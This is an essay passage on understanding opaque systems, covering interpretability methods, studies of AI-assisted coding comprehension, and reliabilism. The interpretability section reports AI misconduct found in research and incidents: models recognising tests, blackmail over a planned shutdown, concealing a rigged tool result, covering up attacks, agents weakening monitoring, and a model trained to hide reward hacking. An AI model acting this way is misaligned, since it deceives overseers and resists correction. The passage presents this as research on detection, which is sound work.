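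This argument requires someone who can take "full, informed responsibility", a standard no individual could meet for a whole 747. It matters more whether people's separate responsibilities together cover the whole system. They can for an airliner, though they did not for the 737 MAX. They come close for a weather simulation, because somebody chose each equation and can defend the choice, even if nobody can follow a run. Koskinen's objection, which is aimed at both simulations and neural networks, is therefore stronger against neural networks. The people who train a network can answer for its data, its objective, its tests and the decision to release it, but they cannot yet answer for most of what its weights do.

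A company can still appoint someone to be responsible for such a system, but if the system is a neural network, there may be nobody who can explain its behaviour to that person. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators could have learned what the rising water level meant by telephoning the right engineer.

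## How much can researchers now read inside a neural network?

No engineer can tell researchers how a neural network does what it does, so they have to work it out by examining the network. They can record every number in it, change any of them, and run it again as often as they like. Neuroscientists have far less access to the brain, and many of them have hoped that enough data would show how it processes information.

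Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that hope on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that people already understand completely. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and written a simulation accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

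### Brain science on a games console

First they disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to one part of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 affected only some of the games. These 385 transistors carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up, but a careless scientist might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

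Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as some neurons respond to light. They found several strong matches, but the five they describe had no direct role in setting the brightness. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

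Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real parts of the design, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip computes. None of the methods produced an explanation like the one an engineering student could give, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends two numbers to an adder and stores the sum. The student could also explain how to build the adder from transistors.

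The games made the test harder because a chip starting a game does many things at once. Jonas and Kording thought disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also recommended that scientists try their methods on systems they already understand before trusting those methods on a brain, and both suggestions apply to neural networks.

### Splitting activations into features

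An activation is the number that a unit produces for a particular input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every word the model processes. Researchers usually treat all the activations in one layer at one word as a point or arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each activation.

The earlier example of temperature and humidity needed two units for two quantities. Large networks seem to represent many more features than they have units, which they can do if the features share units at an angle. Three features fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

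d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Reading a feature means multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, adding the results and treating a negative total as zero. If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the first two are too low. This arrangement, which researchers call superposition, works well only when few features are present at once.

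In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that searches for them. It turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

as small as possible. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and the copy. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. A person or another model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and proposes a name for it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

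The name given to a feature is only a guess, and such guesses can go wrong, as with the transistors that followed the brightness of the screen. Researchers can test the name by strengthening or weakening the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got every one right. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model's score fell to 48.1 per cent, about what random guessing would produce.

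Goel and colleagues traced much of the drop to a single refusal-related feature that kept the model from drawing on the correct option. When they turned that feature down but left the harmful sentence in place, the score rose to 93 per cent. Turning the feature down adds no information about the questions, so the model probably had the right answers available all along. This experiment was more informative than disabling transistors because it isolated one behaviour and tested a specific explanation for it.

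### Why two laboratories changed their aims

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to extend such results to whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the aim as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components and working out how they interact. This would be equivalent to the engineering student's account of the chip.

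Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, had a similar aim but announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately the autoencoders could rebuild activations from few features. The reconstructions improved but remained inexact, and the team could not tell how an error of a given size affected attempts to understand the model.

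The team learned more from practical tests, though many of the results were disappointing. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also gave poor results when researchers used them to remove knowledge from models. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model has facts about a particular person or place.

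Networks are also hard to explain fully because other parts may make up for the loss when researchers switch one part off. An important part can therefore look useless. Agents are even harder to explain because their behaviour develops over many steps and depends partly on chance and on results from outside tools.

The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour contrary to what its developers intend) fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and this was affecting its behaviour. Lindsey's team compared its activations on two prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test,

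v = h(test) − h(no test),

and subtracted a multiple of v while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour came back at a rate of about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, despite the years of work that researchers had put into them. Google DeepMind concluded that a very incomplete understanding had been enough to repair a broken safety test. Its post also admits that it is hard to rule out side effects, since pushing a model's activations around may cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it. The 8 per cent is therefore better as a warning about the original result than as a measurement.

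The post describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and includes no call for others to stop pursuing it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda went further, saying that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

Anthropic announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency. Companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and newer models need to write less of it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than an earlier model's. Anthropic also has to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up what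 they had done, and investigators cannot wait for a complete account of the network.

### Turning activations into text

When asked how it reached an answer, a model may describe steps it never took. Anthropic's Josh Batson told Fortune (2025) of cases in which Claude said it had done a calculation but his team's tools found no evidence of one.

A natural language autoencoder produces a description in words but ties it to the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from three copies of the same language model:

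1. The target model reads some text. Researchers record its activation h at one word, typically about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. The verbaliser receives h in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and produces a new activation, ĥ.
4. A training program adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a close match.

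The target model never changes. The idea is that if a description is enough to rebuild an activation, it must contain much of the same information.

The procedure doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also checked whether the verbaliser and the reconstructor had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made the match only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

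They score the match as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1. The summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and full training to between 0.6 and 0.8. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the activations was still missing.

### From Russian replies to faulty data

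Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but that word does not seem to have caused the switch. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to Russian before the model had reached the word, and the reply was still in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, not English. The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched languages, each time to a different one. In each, the descriptions named the right language well before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

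This suggested a mistake in the training data, where someone might have translated the prompts of Russian conversations into English but left the answers in Russian. Training on such pairs would teach a model to detect traces of Russian in English prompts and to reply in Russian when it found them. Anthropic's researchers later found training examples of this kind.

The faulty examples are much better evidence than the descriptions that led to them, because anyone with access to the data can check them. Retraining the model without those examples would test even more directly whether they caused the problem. Researchers could identify the data that needed repair without knowing how the network detected translated English.

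In another case, the descriptions helped researchers judge whether a false report was planned deception. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculator tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote the result. Using a separate method that estimates how much each feature influences an answer, researchers also found that the model's earlier result had outweighed the tool's.

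### Why a fluent description may be false

The descriptions contain many errors. One, for a poem about a carrot, included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean history, included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though the match between activations improved.

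The training makes these errors less surprising, because it rewards details that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation, even if they are false. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still gives the reconstructor the right topic, Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction most, and removing false but relevant claims worsened it more than removing irrelevant ones. These were average tendencies, too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

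A reader can catch an invented quotation by looking at the text, but has no similar way to check a statement that a model is planning to mislead whoever grades its work. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may add a plausible inference that was not in the activation, and nobody can trace a phrase back to the part of the activation that produced it. It was also first trained on imagined accounts of a model's thoughts, so it would probably write convincing prose about thoughts even where there was little to report.

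Researchers can test some descriptions by editing them. The descriptions for the carrot poem suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the description had captured something that affected the poem, although editing it did not reliably control the ending.

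The amount of text the verbaliser has to generate is another limit. It writes about 500 words or pieces of words for each activation, so reading every point in a 10,000-word text would produce about five million. Investigators therefore have to choose where to look, and they can miss things. When researchers sampled 50 points from each run of one safety test, the readings showed fewer signs that the model had recognised the test than its written reasoning did.

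### The Jacobian lens

A later method gives up sentences and produces only a list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to an activation in a middle layer would affect the final layer, both at that word and later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(middle).

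Multiplying an activation by J and passing the result through the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model say. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that swapping the pattern for "spider" with that for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swapping the pattern for "France" with that for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

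The basic lens applies a fixed multiplication, so it can't produce a made-up explanation, although people may still make one up when they interpret the words it outputs. It finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since made the lens more reliable by discarding groups of activations that produced poor readings.

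The patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Some of what a model does well evidently doesn't depend on the activity the lens can read.

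### What an overseer can learn

Researchers can use these methods to answer some what-if questions that ordinary tests cannot. In a simulated office, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never blackmailed the executive in the original test, but it sometimes did when researchers turned off its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which matters when deciding whether to release the model.

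Reading a model's internals gives only coarse answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model had recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The difference is informative, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating such figures as the true rate at which a model recognises tests. An overseer may learn which way behaviour would change under different conditions, but not by how much.

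Anthropic also tried the method on a model with a known fault, much as Jonas and Kording advised. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The hidden aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent then had to identify the aim without seeing the training data. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools.

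This was a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. A similar search that found nothing in a new model would give an overseer little reassurance. The planted aim may also have been unusually easy to put into words, because the model had learned it partly from documents that described it.

### Is partial reading enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies keep AI out of some high-stakes work because nobody can fully set limits on what a model will do, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He thinks much better interpretability could help set those limits. Partial reading can reveal a fault, but it is poorly suited to setting limits. If the lens produces only innocent words, the model may be harmless, or the harmful process may lie in activity the lens does not capture.

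Other critics worry about how the practical turn will affect research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge every method by its results on practical tasks, the methods that score well will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and thought a demand for results within ten years would steer people away from such discoveries.

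Another commenter replied that most progress comes from limited improvements, and that such improvements could substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody ever "solves" the problem. Anaesthetists, for example, made ether safer to use long before anyone knew how it worked. But they could watch the patient's breathing, whereas a model that recognises a test may give its overseers misleading signs.

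Partial reading is very useful when someone has to make a particular decision soon. Anthropic used it to discover that a perfect test score was misleading, and it helped the company find faulty training data. A complete theory of neural networks would have come too late for either. Partial reading is much less useful when an overseer needs assurance about situations that nobody has examined. Lindsey himself does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. If OpenAI's researchers had read the activations of the agents that weakened the company's monitoring, they might have learned whether the agents represented this as breaking a rule or as part of the job, but they still could not have said what the same agents would do with a different task.

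## Do people lose understanding when AI does the building?

Nobody has ever understood the neural networks that interpretability researchers study, so their builders had no understanding to lose. With ordinary software, a person used to have to write each line and usually had to think about what it would do. AI models now write much of this software. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent, Claude Code, had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. People can read such code, unlike a network's weights, but they can now get a working program without reading it.

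### The theory in a programmer's head

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main thing programmers produce is a theory in their own heads, rather than the text of the program. By "theory" he meant a working knowledge of how the program relates to the job it does, why each part is the way it is, and how to fit in a change. This is close to understanding in the what-if sense, since anyone planning a change has to predict its effects.

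One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, long notes on the design, and advice from the first group. It still proposed, several times, patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The structure already offered a way to do the job, which the notes discussed at length, and the first group spotted the mistakes at once. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's help, the original structure was still visible, but the later additions had made it useless.

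Naur thought that better notes would not have solved the problem. To change a program well, a programmer has to notice that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and no set of rules can list in advance which resemblances will matter. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". That is too strong, because programmers do take over abandoned programs, and someone who can run a program and experiment with it learns things its documents leave out. But the compiler case suggests that the handover can fail even with good documents and helpful authors.

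### Skills that fade without practice

Naur worried about programmers who leave, but people can also lose their understanding of a system they still work with, as Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described two years earlier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers automate an industrial plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, yet an operator who only watches gets no practice. Many of the airline pilots who left out a step when describing how to abandon a take-off were in this position.

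Bainbridge also noticed that early automated plants depended on skills their operators had gained by running plants by hand. The next generation of operators would not have those skills. She thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely step in.

An organisation can lose know-how too. From 1975 to 1989 a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a classified material code-named Fogbank for American nuclear warheads. About a decade later the government decided to refurbish one type of warhead and needed more. By then few records of the process remained, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars recreating the process, and at first the new material had faults they could not explain. In 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the faults arose because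 one ingredient had originally contained an impurity that Fogbank needed, and modern cleaning methods removed that impurity.

The original workers had not known about the impurity, so interviewing every retired worker would not have recovered all the missing knowledge. The old plant had made good Fogbank because people there kept repeating the same process.

### Looking for faults in one's own code

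Programmers who accept code from an AI model may never form a theory of it. The software developer Jason Gorman called the result comprehension debt. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) defines this as the growing gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain and change it. Calling it a debt implies that the team saves time now but will have more work to do later.

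Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested part of this idea in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, published in November, through an experiment with 35 students, university staff and professional developers. Each participant received three small Java programming problems, solved one alone and one with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which problem went with which condition. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two solutions, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a ready-made solution to the third problem. The participants did not know beforehand that they would have to look for faults.

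| | Own code | Code made with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People searching for faults finished 20 per cent faster and found 11 per cent more of them in code they had written themselves than in code they had made with AI. Oertel and colleagues combined the two results into the time needed per fault found, which was about 22 per cent lower for self-written code. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 23 such experiments (p = 0.043). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 38 per cent, so the experiment gives reasonable evidence of a loss but leaves its size very uncertain.

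The loss was also only partial, since people did much better with code they had made with AI than with unseen code. The chatbot had cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half, which saved far more time than the extra 30 seconds people then spent on the search. But they missed one fault in five in the AI code, compared with about one in nine in code they had written themselves, and comparing times leaves out the harm a missed fault might do.

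Memory explained part of the difference. Participants said they spotted 59 per cent of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 per cent in the AI code. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can spot a minus sign without understanding the calculation. But memory is probably not the whole explanation, because people who rated their understanding of a solution higher also found its faults faster.

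How people used the chatbot also seemed to matter. Those who kept more of its code and copied more of the problem description into their prompts took longer to find each fault, and the combination was worse than either habit alone. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Participants also chose their own way of working, so weaker programmers may have relied on the chatbot more. Participants knew the AI code less well, but they did not make up for this by testing it more. Ten, including one who remarked, "That's a problem for my future self," said they had checked it only superficially.

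Each problem needed only one method, a short block of code with a single job, and the search came later in the same session. The chatbot ran Qwen3-32B, a modest open model, with reasoning turned off. In the researchers' own trials, its first attempt at one of the problems failed all ten times. Participants who had to repair its code presumably learned something by doing so. A stronger model would have given them less reason to examine the code, though Oertel and colleagues note that it might also write code closer to what people expect.

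### Learning, recognising and predicting

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what developers learn about an unfamiliar tool by asking 52 of them to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. These developers were not significantly faster, and they scored 17 per cent lower (p = 0.010) on a quiz afterwards, which they took without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is the sort of practice Bainbridge thought operators would lose.

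Shen and Tamkin had difficulty getting people to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the participants they had told not to use AI used it anyway.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested people on their own code, as Oertel and colleagues did, but with an agent. Fifty-four students built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited the code for them. The other half used a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so the study compared two kinds of AI help. The students then answered questions about their code while seeing only short extracts of it.

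When asked which of two equivalent extracts came from their own program, agent users were right 59 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Chatbot users were right 96 per cent of the time. Agent users were also worse at stating the purpose of a piece of code, scoring 63 per cent against 86. But the groups scored almost the same, 74 and 75 per cent, on questions about the effects of changing the code, such as what the page would do if someone renamed the element that displays whose turn it is.

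Balepur and colleagues found no loss of understanding when they measured it with what-if questions. They suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users had learned how the website behaved without learning its code. Each student answered at most three of these questions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

The agent users also did about as well as the other students on a practical test, in which all the students had 20 minutes to add three features with only the restricted chatbot to help. The agent users started with better code but knew it less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

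Some researchers have found no overall difference in understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. With GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but their scores on questions about the application did not change significantly (p = 0.59). They always worked without Copilot first, and what they learned about the application then may have hidden a loss of understanding when they used it. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference among 21 people, though some who relied heavily on AI did well only while they had it.

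Groups of 15 or 21 people are too small to rule out a moderate loss of understanding. Still, Copilot improved the students' code without improving their understanding, so a working program was weaker evidence that its author could explain it.

### Can AI explain the code it writes?

AI models can also explain code, so people may be able to recover the understanding when they need it. Two of Shen and Tamkin's participants seem to have done this. They had the assistant write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 per cent on the quiz. The 12 who came to rely on the assistant to write or debug their code averaged less than 40 per cent. The two who asked questions took about 24 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who handed everything over. But two people is a very small sample, and they may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

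Balepur and colleagues found no such benefit. Six of their agent users asked the agent to explain the project and scored slightly lower on comprehension than users who had pasted in the task's requirements. The six may have asked because they were already confused.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, looked at explanation more directly. Twenty students each read some passages of Java with help from Google's Gemini and some without it. After each passage, they took a quiz without AI. They scored close to the maximum either way, which left little room for Gemini to improve their results. While reading, they pressed a button whenever a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated. They reacted 11 per cent more slowly when they had Gemini, a sign of greater mental effort, but did not report working harder. A few read Gemini's explanations instead of the code.

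The wider research on AI and learning is mixed too. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of science and technology teaching in which AI appeared to help on average, but the benefit disappeared after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The studies also differed so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

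An explanation can also be wrong or incomplete. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can themselves struggle to understand code. Newer models will probably reduce this problem, and most experiments so far used models well behind the best of late 2026. But even a better model cannot read reasons that nobody wrote down. A developer whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that he sometimes has to ask a colleague why code is written the way it is, and that "the model has no way to ask". For code that a model wrote, there may be no colleague to ask. The model can give a reason for its design, but it may have made the reason up afterwards, as with its accounts of its own calculations.

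Explanations therefore seem most useful when they explain how code works, which a reader can check by running it. They are less reliable when they explain why someone chose one design over another, which Naur considered part of the theory.

### Teams and large systems

All these experiments tested individuals, mostly on small programs they had first seen the same day. The worst fears about comprehension debt concern large systems that many people maintain for years, and there is much less evidence about those. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 sources by practitioners, calls for research on how the gap grows over time and for tested measures of what a team understands.

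Ahmad's study comes a little closer to real teamwork. He analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building an app in teams of four to six. Some students put AI code into the app without understanding it and got stuck when they had to change it later. Some pasted in code that did not fit, because the chatbot had never seen the rest of the app. Others stopped working through problems themselves, or knew too little to notice when the AI was wrong. A few avoided the trouble by rewriting the AI's code until they understood it.

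The diaries show how the debt can build up, but not how often it does. Ahmad had no comparison group without AI and relied on the students' descriptions of their own understanding instead of testing it. The students also wrote as individuals, and one student's ignorance of a module does a team little harm if a teammate knows it well.

Teams usually spread such knowledge by talking, and there are signs that developers now talk less. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents reported that when they programmed with AI, they discussed problems with colleagues less and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, 12 of 13 accounts describe AI replacing questions to senior colleagues about how to write a piece of code. The juniors still asked about business rules, project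 conventions and the overall design. Those questions are closer to what Naur meant by a theory, so less understanding may be lost than the drop in conversation suggests.

Managers may not notice a loss of understanding, because they have often treated authorship as a sign of knowledge. A common measure, the truck factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. Software estimates it from records of who wrote what. AI makes this measure less reliable because, as Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse*, a developer who approves an agent's code may understand all of it or none. Wheeler concludes that the number is now meaningless, which is too strong. Oertel and colleagues' participants needed less than half as long per fault in code they had made with AI as in unseen code, so authorship of AI code can still indicate some understanding. It presumably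 indicates much less if the person approved the code without reading it.

Lyu and colleagues' interviews suggest that people do lose understanding when AI does the building. They spoke to 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents, and later surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but could now reach 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt he had to keep going. Their admissions are more believable because they build these tools and have reasons to speak well of them. Most worked at large technology companies, though, so other firms may differ.

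Some of these teams no longer try to catch up. When a bug appears in code that nobody understands, they have the AI find and fix it, then run their existing tests to check that nothing else has broken. Of those surveyed, 54 per cent rated this practice effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the study. This approach keeps the software running, but each repair adds more code that nobody has studied. The tests cover only the cases somebody thought to test, although machine-checked proofs can sometimes cover more.

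One interviewee compared the distrust of AI code to the early distrust of compilers. Programmers once checked the machine code that compilers produced, but most eventually stopped, and hardly anyone thinks they lost an understanding they needed. But a compiler translates a language with fixed rules, so the programmer still makes the decisions and can find them in the original code. A request in English leaves many decisions to the agent, and the team may never learn that there were decisions to make.

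The same interviewee expected teams to stop preserving code. They would keep the specification, the tests and the tools, and have AI write the program from scratch when they needed a new version. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software, and 67 per cent of those surveyed rated the idea effective. Naur also recommended starting again once a program's authors had gone, but he expected the new programmers to form their own theory of the program as they worked. A team that only regenerates its software has to put everything that matters into the specification and the tests, including behaviour that users depend on but nobody has noticed. Such behaviour is as easy to leave out as the impurity in Fogbank.

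## Can a track record or a proof stand in for understanding?

A team that has stopped reading its code still has to decide whether to run it, and a hospital has to decide whether to use a tumour detector that nobody can explain. Both can check how often the system has been right. For some software, people can also prove mathematically that it will never fail in a particular way.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

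In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism. It explains how a child who sees a cup on a table can be justified in believing it is there without knowing how eyes work. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes one, the next cup will probably be good too.

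Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They accept Humphreys' view that no human can check every step of a large simulation. They argue that scientists are still justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Unlike Goldman, who does not require the child to have evidence that eyesight is reliable, they require scientists who call a simulation reliable to be able to give reasons.

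Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons and consider verification and validation among the strongest. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations accurately, and validation means comparing its results with measurements. Expert knowledge is weaker because experts can have idiosyncratic opinions. Climate scientists still have to rely on it more than most, because they have little data for validation.

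Robustness analysis, in which scientists build several different models and check whether they agree, is another source of evidence. Marco Ajelli and colleagues did this in 2010 with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, while the other divided the country into cells and tracked travel between them. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the simulation with cells had 5 to 10 per cent more people falling ill. Agreement is good evidence only if the models are unlikely to share a mistake. These two started from the same initial conditions, so an error there could have made both wrong.

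The last source is the history of the techniques used in the simulation. A good history can mislead people who use a technique in new conditions. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which first flew in 1996 with guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had worked well on the older rocket, but on Ariane 5 it had to store a number related to horizontal speed in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too big, the guidance system failed, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

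The reasons for trusting a simulation may depend on something opaque. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start by placing households at random, using another program to generate the random numbers. If that program is faulty, so are the results, so scientists also need reasons to trust it. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. For a weather forecast, it ends the next day, when anyone can see whether it rained. It may have no such end if nobody can check the result independently.

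### Accurate for the wrong reason

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general, including neural networks. He groups the evidence for reliability into technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and theories, and scrutiny by other people through debate, replication and trials.

He includes more than performance because of cases like the neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked criminals above non-criminals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, it did no better than chance, so it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

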